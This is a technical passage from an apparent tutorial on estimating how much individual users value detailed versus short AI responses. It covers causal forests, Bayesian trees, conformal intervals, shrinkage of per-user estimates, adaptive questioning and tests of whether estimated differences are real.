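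A drawback of honesty is that each tree has fewer ratings for finding real differences. *Honesty in Causal Forests* (Hou and Fernández-Loría, 2025) compared forests with and without honesty on 7,004 datasets with real characteristics and simulated outcomes. Forests without honesty estimated the effects more accurately in 75% of the datasets. To match their accuracy, honest forests needed up to 27% more data where effects varied strongly relative to the noise, and about 7% less where they varied least relative to it.

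Hou and Fernández-Loría suggest choosing whether to use honesty by comparing performance on held-out data, and using a separate honest forest when the analyst needs confidence intervals. Ratings of single responses are noisy, which is a reason to keep honesty on in a small feedback dataset. But Hou and Fernández-Loría also caution that when the signal is weak enough for honesty to help, it may be too weak for any causal forest to work well.

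### From trees to weights on similar users

A single tree depends heavily on the sample, and its estimates jump at the borders between leaves. A forest combines hundreds or thousands of trees, each grown on a different random subsample and limited to a random selection of characteristics at each split. Wager and Athey average the trees' estimates. Athey, Tibshirani and Wager use the trees only to measure which users are similar, and then estimate the effect once.

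Let $L_b(x)$ be the set of users in tree $b$ who fall into the same leaf as a user with characteristics $x$. In an honest tree, this set includes only users from the half reserved for estimation. With $B$ trees, user $i$ gets the weight

$$\alpha_i(x)=\frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\frac{\mathbf 1\{i\in L_b(x)\}}{|L_b(x)|}$$

If user $i$ shares a leaf with this profile in a quarter of the trees, and those leaves hold 10 users each, her weight is 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.025. The weights add up to 1. Older methods also average over nearby users, but they define "nearby" in advance. In a forest, two users can differ greatly in age and still count as neighbors if age does not change the effect.

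The weights then go into a local estimating equation. In its general form, the quantity of interest $\theta(x)$ satisfies

$$E\big[\psi_{\theta(x),\nu(x)}(O_i)\mid X_i=x\big]=0$$

where $O_i$ is the data on user $i$, $\nu(x)$ is anything else that has to be estimated along the way, and $\psi$ is a function that averages to zero at the correct values. Different choices of $\psi$ give means, medians or treatment effects, which is why these forests are "generalized".

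For the effect of a detailed answer, $\theta$ is $\tau$, $\nu$ is a baseline rating $c$, and

$$\psi_{\tau,c}(Y_i,W_i)=(Y_i-\tau W_i-c)\begin{pmatrix}1\\W_i\end{pmatrix}$$

The first line requires the errors to average zero. With the first, the second requires them to be uncorrelated with the kind of answer. The forest replaces the expectation with a weighted sum and solves

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\alpha_i(x)\,\psi_{\hat\tau(x),\hat c(x)}(Y_i,W_i)=0$$

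The causal forest estimate amounts to a weighted regression of ratings on the kind of answer, in which similar users count most. Solving this regression once has an advantage over solving it in each tree and averaging the results, because solutions from a few noisy ratings are generally biased and averaging does not remove the bias.

### Residualizing

Leaves are never perfectly uniform, so confounding can remain within them. In the confounded log described earlier, a leaf that mixes experts and novices in the same proportions as the population would give an estimated effect of +6.5 instead of zero.

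Athey, Tibshirani and Wager deal with this by residualizing, which they call local centering. Two preliminary forests predict each user's rating, $\hat m(X_i)$, and her propensity, $\hat e(X_i)$. These predictions are out-of-bag, meaning that they come only from trees whose subsample did not include her. The causal forest then works with what is left over:

$$\hat\tau(x)=\frac{\sum_i \alpha_i(x)\,\big(Y_i-\hat m(X_i)\big)\big(W_i-\hat e(X_i)\big)}{\sum_i \alpha_i(x)\,\big(W_i-\hat e(X_i)\big)^2}$$

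*Estimating Treatment Effects with Causal Forests* (Athey and Wager, 2019) presents this as a local version of the R-learner. If the predictions are correct, it gives zero in the mixed leaf.

In simulations with both confounding and varying effects, residualizing cut the forest's mean squared error by 52% to 63%. It made almost no difference without confounding, but in those simulations users' characteristics did not predict the average outcome, so there was nothing to subtract. In feedback data, subtracting the expected rating also removes predictable differences in how generously users rate. Known assignment probabilities should again replace $\hat e$, as Sverdrup, Petukhova and Wager (2024) advise in *Estimating Treatment Effect Heterogeneity in Psychiatry*.

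### What the confidence interval covers

Wager and Athey proved that, in large samples, a causal forest's estimate at a given profile is normally distributed around the true CATE. Besides unconfoundedness and overlap, the proof requires honest trees, average outcomes that change smoothly with users' characteristics, and subsamples that become a small share of the data as the dataset grows. Each split must also leave a minimum share of users on both sides, and each characteristic must have some chance of being chosen for the split.

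To estimate the width of the interval, Athey, Tibshirani and Wager grow the trees in small bags. All trees in a bag draw on the same random half of the data. If the estimates vary more between bags than the randomness of individual trees can explain, the extra variation comes from the data, and its size gives the standard error $\hat\sigma(x)$. The 95% interval is $\hat\tau(x)\pm1.96\,\hat\sigma(x)$.

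In samples of realistic size, the intervals can contain the true effect much less often than the theory implies. In one simulation by Wager and Athey with 10,000 observations, the effect depended on two characteristics and rose steeply where both were high. The 95% intervals contained the true effect 94% of the time when the data included only those two characteristics, but 73% of the time when six irrelevant ones were added. The mean squared error hardly changed. When a user's effect is extreme, most of the similar users the forest averages over have less extreme effects, so the estimate is too moderate and the interval is centered in the wrong place. With feedback data, the intervals would be least reliable for the users who gain or lose the most from a response.

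Even a perfect interval covers only the mean effect for users with a given profile. In the running example, a large dataset might give experts an estimate of +12 with an interval from 10 to 14, but 95% of individual experts have effects between about −8 and +32. The coverage guarantee also applies to only one profile at a time. If an analyst calculates 95% intervals for 1,000 profiles, about 50 will miss the true mean effect even if the method works as intended.

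### Settings for feedback data

A forest, like a meta-learner, should not treat one user's many ratings as coming from different people. Suppose 100 experts each rate 100 detailed and 100 short answers. If we treat all 20,000 ratings as independent, we get a standard error of 0.3 points for the experts' average effect. The correct standard error is just over 1 point. More ratings from the same experts can't bring it below 1, because the effect varies between experts with a standard deviation of 10 points.

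Athey and Wager faced the same problem in data on 10,391 students in 76 schools, simulated from a study of a program to change students' beliefs about intelligence. Their forest draws schools first and then a set number of students from each. It treats a student as out-of-bag for a tree only if that tree used nobody from the student's school. The estimated effects varied between students, but with this adjustment neither of their two checks found significant differences in the effect.

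With feedback data, each user takes the place of a school. The two halves of an honest tree should also contain different users, or one person's quirks can influence both the splits and the estimates. Drawing the same number of ratings from each user keeps heavy users from dominating, and suits a developer who wants to predict effects for new users. A developer who cares about the average conversation would give frequent users more weight. *Leveraging machine learning to estimate individualized treatment effects in cluster-randomized trials* (2026) uses the same sampling scheme when everyone in a cluster receives the same treatment. The scheme would suit an experiment that gives each user only detailed or only short answers.

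The minimum leaf size sets the smallest number of ratings a local comparison can use. With five ratings of each kind of answer in a leaf, rating noise gives the estimated effect a standard error of about 13 points. With 50 of each, the standard error falls to 4 points, but larger leaves are more likely to mix users with different effects. The minimum is normally a number of ratings, not users, and all of one user's ratings fall into the same leaf if the forest uses only fixed user characteristics. A single PRISM participant with 21 ratings could therefore fill a leaf, unless the analyst limits how many ratings each tree draws from each user.

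The way trees search for splits makes very small leaves a particular danger. Cattaneo, Klusowski and Yu (2025), in *Accuracy Limits of Causal Trees for Individualized Treatment Effects*, studied the simplest case, where treatment is random and everyone has the same effect. Standard splitting then often cuts off a handful of people at the edge of a group, where a few noisy outcomes look like a large effect. They prove that a tree's worst error can shrink more slowly than any power of the sample size, even if the tree is honest and its average error is small.

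The guarantees for forests avoid this problem by assuming balanced splits, so analysts should enforce a minimum share of users on each side of a split. Athey and Wager choose the leaf size and other settings by minimizing the R-learner's loss on out-of-bag predictions.

The rule that a user's history must end before the response applies to every variable in the forest. Suppose an analyst includes whether the user asked a follow-up question. Users who ask one after a detailed answer may be confused, while those who ask one after a short answer may have wanted more. Comparing the two groups' ratings would not show what detail is worth to either group. A user's average rating is safe to include if it covers only earlier conversations, but not if it includes the rating under analysis. *A Causal Framework for Estimating Heterogeneous Effects of On-Demand Tutoring* (2026) follows this rule by summarizing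 each student as 50 numbers that a neural network calculated just before the tutoring.

### Too many embedding dimensions

An embedding of a user's prompts may contain much information about her expertise, but a forest has trouble using it because each split uses only one number, while embeddings typically spread a concept over many. Suppose expertise is a continuous score that accounts for the same variance in effects as before, 96, and that 100 of an embedding's 768 dimensions contribute to it equally. Splitting on any one of them at its midpoint then scores only about 0.6. With 1,000 ratings, noise gives a useless dimension an average score of 1.6, and the best of several hundred useless dimensions a score of about 18. The first splits will therefore mostly reflect noise.

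Even smaller numbers of irrelevant variables make estimates somewhat less accurate. *Explaining Heterogeneous Treatment Effects with Causal Forests and the Hoeffding Functional Decomposition* (2026) simulated 10,000 observations with 20 correlated characteristics, two of which changed the effect. The best of three methods recovered only 40% of the variation due to the interaction between those two. More data helps. In *Forest Kernel Balancing Weights* (2025), which uses forests to adjust for confounding, performance began to deteriorate with 100 characteristics in a smaller sample, but with 2,000 observations it was close to the performance with 10 characteristics.

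The best remedy is probably to turn the embedding into a few meaningful variables before growing the forest. For example, the analyst could train a model to predict expertise from prompts, using other users whose expertise is known. The analyst could also use principal component analysis, which compresses an embedding into the few combinations of dimensions that vary most. These combinations may reflect the topics people ask about more than their tastes, because the method ignores the ratings.

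*Agent Verifiers in Counterfactual Analysis* (2026) grows causal forests on embeddings compressed in this way. As a check, it also fits a penalized linear R-learner to the full embeddings, which have 256 to 768 dimensions. A linear model can add up weak signals from many dimensions, and the penalty pulls the estimates towards one constant effect when the evidence for differences is weak.

Athey and Wager first grow a pilot forest on all the variables, then a second forest on only the variables that the pilot split on reasonably often. As with the R-learner, potential confounders need to be included only in the models for $\hat m$ and $\hat e$, which do not have to be forests.

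### Tree ensembles for conjoint experiments

The closest worked relative of this approach comes from political science. Robinson and Duch, in *How to detect heterogeneity in conjoint experiments*, estimate how much each randomized feature of an option matters to different people. They use Bayesian additive regression trees (BART), in which each small tree explains what the other trees have missed, and which produce many plausible sets of predictions instead of one. Applied to AI responses, their method would work like this:

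1. Fit one BART model to everyone's choices, using the features of each response and the characteristics of each user to predict whether she chose it.
2. For every response a user judged, predict the chance that she would choose it with jargon and without, leaving everything else the same. The difference is the effect of jargon on that single judgment.
3. Average these differences over all of the user's judgments to get an effect for her.

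Steps 1 and 2 amount to an S-learner. Robinson and Duch also show that a causal forest can replace BART.

They applied the method to a survey in which 15,536 people in 13 countries chose who should get a COVID-19 vaccine first. Each person made eight choices between two imagined recipients. Respondents further to the left gave more priority to recipients with low incomes, and the correlation between ideology and the personal effects estimated by BART was −0.75. Separate regressions for each respondent showed almost no correlation. BART used ideology as an input to its estimates, so the −0.75 doesn't measure how well ideology predicts people's true effects.

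To get an interval for one person, Robinson and Duch pool the model's predictions for all of that person's judgments and take the middle 95%. They tested these intervals in seven simulated settings. With 500 people, the intervals contained the true personal effect between 96% and 99.5% of the time, so they were somewhat too wide. Coverage fell to 94% with 1,500 people and 90% with 5,000, probably because larger samples narrow the intervals faster than they remove BART's tendency to pull extreme effects towards the average.

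In these simulations, each person's true average effect depended only on recorded characteristics, so the tests don't show how well the intervals work for people who differ from others with the same profile. Robinson and Duch acknowledge that two people with identical characteristics who judge identical options get identical predictions, even if they chose differently. In the running example, the model would predict that detail benefits every expert with the same recorded characteristics, including the 12% who are better off with the short answer.

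## Estimating the effect for one user

Causal forests and the pooled model of Robinson and Duch predict the same effect for all users with the same recorded characteristics. A developer who wants to know how much one user values detail in a response can record more about her, so that fewer people share her profile, or collect many ratings from her.

### Recording more characteristics

Even a perfect estimate of the CATE would leave one novice's effect uncertain, because 95% of novices have effects between about −28 and +12. If the developer also recorded each user's job, and jobs explained half of the remaining variance, the standard deviation around the CATE would fall from 10 points to about 7. It would fall to zero only if the records contained everything that shapes a user's taste for detail.

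Each added characteristic also makes the CATE harder to estimate, because fewer users resemble any given profile. Suppose the analyst assumes only that the effect varies smoothly with $d$ characteristics. With $n$ users, the typical error then shrinks in proportion to

$$n^{-1/(2+d/\gamma)}$$

where $\gamma$ measures smoothness. A smoothness of 2 means, roughly, that neither the effect nor its slope ever jumps. This is the standard rate for estimating an unknown function, and it implies that halving the error takes $2^{\,2+d/\gamma}$ times as much data.

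| Characteristics | Data needed to halve the error, at smoothness 2 |
|---|---|
| 2 | 8 times as much |
| 5 | 23 times |
| 10 | 128 times |
| 20 | 4,096 times |

For an embedding with 768 dimensions, the multiplier has 117 digits. The formula describes the worst case, and an analyst can do much better if only two of 20 characteristics change the effect and the method finds them. A linear model also avoids this multiplier, but its estimates are wrong where the effect is not linear.

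The standard rate applies to an analyst who sees both potential outcomes for every user. Kennedy, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Minimax rates for heterogeneous causal effect estimation*, worked out when it is still achievable with only one. They derived the minimax rate, which is the fastest rate at which any method can reduce its worst-case error. It depends on $s$, the average smoothness of the propensity and of the mean rating of the short answer. The standard rate is out of reach if

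$$s < \frac{d/4}{1+d/(2\gamma)}$$

and the error then shrinks only in proportion to $n^{-1/(1+d/(2\gamma)+d/(4s))}$. With 20 characteristics and $\gamma=2$, the threshold is 0.83. If the propensity and the ratings vary so erratically that $s$ is only 0.5, halving the error takes about 65,000 times as much data instead of 4,096. Kennedy and colleagues also built a version of the R-learner that achieves the minimax rate under some further conditions.

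Assigning answers at random avoids this extra error because a constant propensity is perfectly smooth, but estimation still gets harder as the number of characteristics grows. *Global minimax rates for heterogeneous treatment effect estimation* (Liu and Neykov, 2026) shows the same threshold for the error averaged over all profiles. The largest error at any profile shrinks slightly more slowly than this average, which matters to a developer who chooses an answer for each user separately.

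### Intervals for individual effects

An analyst can also report a range that probably contains a user's effect. *Conformal Inference of Counterfactuals and Individual Treatment Effects*, by Lei and Candès, constructs such ranges for the difference between a user's two potential ratings on one occasion. For a user who saw the detailed answer in a randomized experiment, the method works as follows:

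1. Take some of the users who saw the short answer, and fit a model that predicts, for each profile, a range containing 95% of their ratings.
2. Check these ranges on the other users who saw the short answer. Widen or narrow all the ranges by the same amount until they contain 95% of the ratings.
3. Subtract the range for the user's profile from the rating she gave the detailed answer.

If a user rated the detailed answer 80 and the range for her rating of the short answer is 25 to 95, the effect (detailed minus short) lies between −15 and +55. For a user who has rated neither answer, the estimate needs a range for each. Subtracting one range from the other works but gives an unnecessarily wide interval. Lei and Candès therefore train a model on the intervals of users who have rated one answer and use it to predict intervals for new users.

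In a randomized experiment, the basic method guarantees 95% coverage at any sample size, even if the model in step 1 is poor. With observational data, coverage is approximately 95% if the analyst estimates either the propensities or the rating ranges well. But this coverage is an average over users, so the intervals could contain the effect for 99% of novices and only 89% of experts. No method can guarantee useful intervals for every profile without further assumptions.

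The intervals can also be too wide to show whether an effect is positive or negative. Lei and Candès applied their method to the simulated school data that Athey and Wager had analyzed. No student's interval lay entirely above zero until the confidence level fell below 75%, and none lay entirely below zero even at 50%.

*Individual Treatment Effect* (Zhang and Richardson, 2025) shows that more data would not necessarily help for outcomes such as thumbs up or down. Suppose 70% of users approve of the detailed answer and 62% approve of the short one. It might be that 8% approve only of the detailed answer and nobody approves only of the short one, or that 38% approve only of the detailed answer and 30% only of the short one. If each user judges only one answer, the data cannot distinguish the two cases, so a valid 95% interval for one user's effect has to cover the full range of possible effects,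 from −1 to +1. The same is true whenever both approval rates lie between 5% and 95%.

With numerical ratings, the width depends on how the two potential ratings correlate among users with the same characteristics. Suppose experts' ratings of each kind of answer follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 25 points.

| Correlation between the two ratings | 95% of effects lie within |
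|---|---|
| −1 | 98 points of the mean |
| 0 | 69 points |
| 0.5 | 49 points |
| 0.9 | 22 points |

Bodik, Huang and Yu (2025), in *Cross-World Assumption and Refining Prediction Intervals for Individual Treatment Effects*, argue that analysts can often defend a lower bound on this correlation, even though the data do not reveal it. In a trial of a blood pressure drug, for example, genes and habits affect a patient's blood pressure in much the same way with or without the drug. Intervals built on such assumptions are often less than a third as wide as those of competing methods.

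A high correlation is harder to defend for AI responses. Generous users rate both a detailed answer and a short one highly, which raises the correlation, but users who love detail rate the detailed answer higher and the short one lower, which reduces it. Zhang and Richardson point out that a crossover study, in which the same people try both treatments, would provide more information.

### Many ratings from the same user

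In an n-of-1 trial, doctors run a crossover experiment on a single patient. According to *A Comparison of Four Methods for the Analysis of N-of-1 Trials*, the patient goes through several cycles, each with both treatments in random order and a washout period between them so the first can wear off.

Zhirkov, in *Estimating and Using Individual Marginal Component Effects from Conjoint Experiments*, estimates personal effects from surveys that randomize several features at once. An individual marginal component effect is the effect of one feature on one person's ratings, averaged over the other features. Zhirkov fits a separate regression for each respondent $i$, with $j$ numbering the profiles that the respondent rated:

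$$y_{ij}=\alpha_i+\beta_i x_{ij}+\varepsilon_{ij}$$

If $x_{ij}$ is 1 when the feature is present and 0 when it is absent, the estimate of $\beta_i$ is the respondent's mean rating with the feature minus their mean rating without it.

In the survey, each respondent rated 30 profiles of imaginary immigrants to the United States on a scale from 0 to 10. Of 1,003 respondents, 74 gave every profile the same rating, which left 929 for the analysis. A preference counts as reliable in the table if its 95% confidence interval excludes zero.

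| Feature | Reliably for | Reliably against | No reliable preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No past immigration violation | 41.6% | 0.8% | 57.7% |
| College education | 24.0% | 1.2% | 74.8% |
| Good English | 21.3% | 1.2% | 77.5% |
| White | 4.4% | 3.6% | 92.0% |
| Young | 3.8% | 3.2% | 93.0% |
| Female | 2.7% | 2.9% | 94.4% |

Even if nobody cared about a feature, chance alone would put about 2.5% of respondents in each of the "reliable" columns. The results for race, age and gender are close to that. The few people who seem to prefer immigrants with less education or poor English could also be in those columns by chance.

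Zhirkov interprets the last column partly as widespread indifference, but 30 ratings are too few to establish that. In the running example, if a user rates 15 detailed and 15 short answers, the standard error of their estimated effect is 7.3 points. With that standard error, about 56% of experts would show no reliable preference, although almost all of them have one and the average expert gains 12 points.

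Zhirkov recommends having each person rate at least 20 profiles and ideally close to 30, the point at which careless answering becomes a problem. He also advises using ratings instead of choices and giving each feature as few versions as possible. In Robinson and Duch's vaccine survey, each person made only eight choices, and about 34% of the effects estimated by separate regressions fell outside the possible range of −1 to +1.

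Separate regressions rely on the usual assumptions of conjoint experiments: profiles are randomized independently, a person's tastes stay the same throughout, one profile does not affect the rating of the next (no carryover), and the order of profiles does not matter. Carryover is a particular risk with AI responses because people learn from them. Someone who has just read a detailed answer about a medicine may need only a short answer to her next question about it, and a washout period will not make her forget what she learned. Using unrelated questions reduces this risk.

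Zhirkov compared average effects between profiles shown early and late, and found no difference. Such a test can miss changes in individuals, because opposite changes cancel out in the average.

### Shrinkage

A user's own ratings are noisy, while her group's mean ignores how she differs from the group. Shrinkage combines the two. Let $\hat\delta_i$ be the difference between user $i$'s mean ratings of $k$ detailed and $k$ short answers, and let $\tau_g$ be the mean effect in her group. The combined estimate is

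$$\hat\tau_i=\lambda\,\hat\delta_i+(1-\lambda)\,\tau_g$$

To choose the weight $\lambda$, let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of the rating noise and $\omega$ the standard deviation of true effects within the group. The noise in $\hat\delta_i$ has variance $2\sigma^2/k$. The expected squared error of the combined estimate is therefore

$$\lambda^2\,\frac{2\sigma^2}{k}+(1-\lambda)^2\,\omega^2$$

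Setting the derivative with respect to $\lambda$ to zero gives the best weight:

$$\lambda=\frac{\omega^2}{\omega^2+2\sigma^2/k}$$

In the running example, $\sigma=20$ and $\omega=10$, so $\lambda=k/(k+8)$. The table compares typical errors in points. Using the group mean alone gives an error of 10.

| Ratings of each kind | Weight on the user's own data | Error of own data alone | Error after shrinkage |
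|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.11 | 28.3 | 9.4 |
| 3 | 0.27 | 16.3 | 8.5 |
| 8 | 0.50 | 10.0 | 7.1 |
| 20 | 0.71 | 6.3 | 5.3 |
| 32 | 0.80 | 5.0 | 4.5 |

Until a user has rated eight answers of each kind, her own data alone predict her effect less accurately than the group mean does. Suppose an expert rates short answers 20 points higher than detailed ones on average. After three ratings of each kind, her combined estimate is still positive:

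$$0.27\times(-20)+0.73\times 12\approx +3$$

If the same gap persists after 20 ratings of each kind, the estimate is about −11, and the developer should give her short answers.

These figures assume that the noise in the two ratings is independent. If a user rates both answers to the same question, and three quarters of the noise variance is common to both ratings, that shared noise cancels out in the difference. The weight becomes $k/(k+2)$, so reaching a weight of 0.8 takes eight pairs instead of 32. Better characteristics lower the weight on a user's own data. If they reduced $\omega$ to 5 points, a user would need 32 ratings of each kind before her own data received half the weight, because the group mean would already be a good guess.

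Analysts who skip shrinkage will see too much variety. With three ratings of each kind, the unshrunk estimates for experts have a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{10^2+16.3^2}\approx 19 \text{ points}$$

although the true effects have one of only 10. About 27% of experts would appear to be better off with the short answer, compared with 12% in truth. The shrunk estimates err in the other direction. Their standard deviation is about 5 points, and only 1% of them are negative. They are the best guesses for individual users, but counting them does not show how many users a response harms.

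In practice, the analyst has to estimate the group mean and both standard deviations from the data, which is called empirical Bayes. With only three ratings of each kind, some users' ratings will agree closely by luck, and estimating the noise separately for each user would give these users far too much weight. Senn (2024), in *The analysis of continuous data from n-of-1 trials using paired cycles*, recommends pooling the noise variance across people for this reason. The variance of true effects is the variance of the unshrunk estimates minus the noise variance, here 367 − 267 = 100. With 100 experts, that figure has a standard error of about 52, so the analyst would know only that $\omega$ is probably around 7 to 12 points.

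An analyst can replace the group mean with a prediction of the user's effect, such as one from a causal forest, so that the estimate uses both the user's characteristics and her own ratings. *Covariate-Powered Empirical Bayes Estimation* (2019) develops this approach for any prediction model.

Shrinkage is least accurate for users who differ most from their group, and they need the most ratings before the system serves them well. If an expert's true effect is −15, her estimate after three ratings of each kind will average +4.6, which has the wrong sign. *Robust Empirical Bayes Confidence Intervals* (2020) provides intervals for shrunk estimates, but their coverage also holds on average and not for each user.

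### Tastes that change between occasions

Twenty ratings of each kind are weaker evidence about a user if they all come from one conversation, because she may have been in a hurry at the time. Suppose the value of detail to her varies between conversations with a standard deviation of 10 points, the same as the variation between users within a group. The table shows how much weight to give her own data in that case.

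| Where the 20 ratings of each kind come from | Weight on the user's own data |
|---|---|
| One conversation | 0.42 |
| 20 conversations, one of each kind per conversation | 0.69 |

Even unlimited ratings from a single conversation would have a weight of only 0.5, so spreading ratings over many conversations helps more than collecting more in one. But if the developer wants to choose answers for the current conversation, the ratings from that conversation are the most relevant.

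A lasting change in a user makes an average of all her ratings misleading. Suppose a novice learns her subject and the value of detail to her rises from −8 to +12. An average of equally many old and new ratings gives +2, which is wrong for both periods. Giving recent ratings more weight corrects this but leaves less data. The change is also hard to detect from her ratings alone. With 10 ratings of each kind before the change and 10 of each kind after, the estimated change has a standard error of about 13 points, so a real change of 20 would often go unnoticed.

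A system could instead infer a user's tastes from her latest choices. Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, studied a simple transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, that predicts a person's next choice from earlier ones without retraining. They proved that its predictions can remain wrong for some people even when it has unlimited choices from them to work with.

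The network uses a fixed linear rule to convert a person's average choices into feature weights, but choice rates level off as tastes get stronger. With a single feature, a rule that is correct for a weight of 1 would estimate a weight of 3 as about 2. Adding response times solves this problem in the model studied, but the proof covers only a single-layer network with simplified attention, so it does not show that choices alone are never enough. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to one user's choices approaches her true weights as the choices accumulate, provided her tastes stay the same.

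### Choosing what to ask next

Rating answers takes effort, so a developer should ask new users first, because their ratings reduce the estimation error most. In the running example, a new user's first pair of ratings, one of each kind, reduces the error variance of her shrunk estimate from 100 to 89, while her 21st pair reduces it only from 28.6 to 27.6.

It also helps to ask about the kind of answer a user has rated least. If she has rated five detailed answers and one short one, the noise variance of her estimated effect is

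$$400\times\left(\tfrac15+\tfrac11\right)=480$$

Rating another short answer would reduce it to 280, but rating another detailed one would reduce it only to 467.

One question can also provide information about several tastes. If users' tastes for detail and for jargon were correlated at 0.6, knowing a user's taste for detail would remove 36% of the variance in her taste for jargon. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (2026) uses such relationships between tastes. It describes each user by the criteria she cares about and what she wants on each one. The method first learns from other people's complete profiles which preferences tend to occur together, then chooses questions for the new user one at a time.

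The alternative is to train the questioning system only on how well its final answer suited the user. The training data this requires grows exponentially with the number of questions, while the data needed to learn from complete profiles grows only polynomially with the number of criteria. In tests on four kinds of reasoning task, learning from profiles also produced answers that fitted users' preferences better. *Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries* (2025) instead presents a method for learning about a user by having her compare pairs of responses.

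How many questions this saves depends on how strongly different tastes are correlated. In Zhirkov's survey, the strongest correlation between two individual effects was only 0.18, between the preferences for good English and for a college education. The true correlation is probably higher, because noise in the estimates pulls correlations towards zero.

Learning about a user can also mean showing her answers that she will probably like less. A greedy system avoids this by always giving each user the response that currently looks best for her. *Personalized Alignment Revisited* (2026) proves that the total loss from poor choices can stay limited, however long the system runs, only if users differ enough in ways that affect which response is best. When they do, a greedy system can keep the loss limited. In the paper's simulations, a greedy system incurred losses only early on, while it was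 identifying users' tastes.

A greedy system can miss later changes in a user's tastes. An expert who receives only detailed answers never gets to rate the short ones that might now suit her better. Occasionally showing her short answers at random keeps her ratings of both kinds up to date.

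## Testing whether the estimated differences are real

Meta-learners, causal forests and personal estimates can all predict different effects for different users even when detail is worth the same to everyone. An analyst therefore has to check the predictions on data the model has not seen. Predicted effects are harder to check than predicted ratings, because these data contain users' ratings but never the difference between a user's two potential ratings.

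### Why accurate predictions are not enough

A model can predict ratings well and still get every effect wrong. Suppose users in the running example differ in how generously they rate, with a standard deviation of 15 points, and ignore differences in effects within each group. One model accounts fully for each user's generosity but swaps the mean ratings of the detailed and the short answer, so it predicts that detail lowers experts' ratings by 12 points and raises novices' by 8. Its typical error in predicting a rating is $\sqrt{20^2+96}\approx 22$ points. Another model gets both effects right but ignores generosity, and its typical error is larger, at $\sqrt{20^2+15^2}=25$ points.

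The spread of the predicted effects is no better as evidence. *HTE I*, a tutorial chapter on heterogeneous effects, warns that widely spread predictions may be noise and that tightly clustered ones may only mean the dataset was too small to reveal differences.

The tests below instead use the DR-learner's pseudo-outcomes for held-out users, which are noisy individually but average to the true effect.

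### The calibration regression

Chernozhukov, Demirer and colleagues (2017), in *Generic Machine Learning Inference on Heterogenous Treatment Effects in Randomized Experiments*, treat the predicted effect $\hat\tau(X)$ as a stand-in that may be badly wrong, and ask how well it tracks the true effect. The analyst fits the model on one part of the data. In the simplest version of the test, the analyst then regresses the pseudo-outcomes $\hat\varphi_i$ of the remaining users on their predicted effects:

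$$\hat\varphi_i=\beta_1+\beta_2\big(\hat\tau(X_i)-\bar\tau\big)+\varepsilon_i, \qquad \beta_2=\frac{\text{Cov}(\tau(X),\hat\tau(X))}{\text{Var}(\hat\tau(X))}$$

Here $\bar\tau$ is the mean predicted effect. If the slope $\beta_2$ is 1, users whose predicted effects differ by 10 points have true effects that differ by 10 points on average. A slope of 0.2 means the true effects differ by only 2 points, which is typical of overfitting. A slope of zero means either that the predictions are noise or that the effect does not vary. *HTE I* fits a causal forest to a survey experiment that asked some respondents whether the government spends too much on "welfare" and others whether it spends too much on "assistance to the poor". The slope is 0.91, with a standard error of 0.05.

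A slope of 1 does not show that the model has found all the variation. If users' native language were weakly related to the effect of detail, a model that correctly predicted the mean effect for each language would also have a slope of 1.

The intercept $\beta_1$ estimates the average effect, so it should be close to $\bar\tau$. The grf package reports this check as a ratio that should equal 1. The ratio becomes unstable when the average effect is near zero, as in the running example, so in that case it is better to compare $\beta_1$ and $\bar\tau$ directly.

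### Groups sorted by predicted effect

Chernozhukov and colleagues also sort held-out users into groups by predicted effect and estimate the true average effect in each:

$$\gamma_k=E\big[\tau(X)\mid \hat\tau(X)\text{ falls in group }k\big]$$

The estimate for each group is its mean pseudo-outcome. If the model works, these means rise from the lowest group to the highest. If they are flat or out of order, this sample does not confirm the differences the model predicted. In the welfare experiment, the size of the wording effect changed steadily across five groups, from 44 to 21 percentage points.

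In the running example, we can compare the 40% of held-out users who have the highest predicted effects to the other 60%. The table shows the expected results for three models. The first correctly separates experts from other users and predicts +12 or −8. The useless model predicts random numbers with a standard deviation of 20 points. The overfitted model adds the same random numbers to the correct group effects.

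| Model | Predicted gap | True effect, top 40% | True effect, the rest | True gap | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect for expertise | 20 | +12 | −8 | 20 | 1 |
| Useless | 32 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Overfitted | 36 | +4.5 | −3.0 | 7.5 | 0.19 |

The two bad models predict the largest differences. The overfitted model's predictions are still partly informative, because experts make up 63% of its top group, compared with 40% of all users. Multiplying its predictions by the slope would correct their size but leave any misplaced users in the wrong group.

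Even a model that predicted every user's individual effect perfectly would raise the true gap only from 20 to about 23 points. Passing this test therefore shows that a model can distinguish between groups, but gives little evidence of whether it can distinguish between two experts.

The result also depends on how the analyst divides the data, and an analyst who tries several divisions may be tempted to report the best result. Chernozhukov and colleagues repeat the procedure over many random divisions and report the median estimate. To allow for the extra uncertainty, they double the median p-value. They also form an interval from the median lower limit and the median upper limit of the 95% intervals, and claim only 90% confidence for it.

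### Rank-weighted effects and Qini curves

The choice of 40% was convenient because we knew the share of experts. Yadlowsky, Shah and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Treatment Prioritization Rules via Rank-Weighted Average Treatment Effects*, avoid having to choose a cutoff. They calculate how much more the top fraction $u$ of users gains than the average user, for every $u$:

$$\text{TOC}(u)=E\big[Y(1)-Y(0)\mid \text{top fraction } u \text{ by } \hat\tau\big]-E\big[Y(1)-Y(0)\big]$$

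This is the targeting operator characteristic. A rank-weighted average treatment effect summarizes the curve in one number, and the two common versions are

$$\text{AUTOC}=\int_0^1 \text{TOC}(u)\,du, \qquad \text{Qini}=\int_0^1 u\,\text{TOC}(u)\,du$$

The second measure, the Qini coefficient, is the area between the Qini curve and a straight line. The curve shows the total gain from treating more and more users in order of predicted effect, and the line shows the gain from treating the same number at random. A useless ranking gives zero on both measures. In the running example, the perfect model has an AUTOC of 7.3 and a Qini coefficient of 2.4. The overfitted model's Qini coefficient is 1.2, so its ranking is about half as valuable as the perfect model's, even though it exaggerates the differences fivefold.

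AUTOC gives the most weight to the first few users in the ranking, while the Qini coefficient weights both ends equally. In simulations by Yadlowsky and colleagues, AUTOC was better at detecting differences when the treatment affected only about 10% of people, and the Qini coefficient was better when it affected most people. The analyst should choose between them before seeing the results. Yadlowsky and colleagues compute a p-value from the measure's standard error, which they estimate by recalculating the measure on many random halves of the test data.

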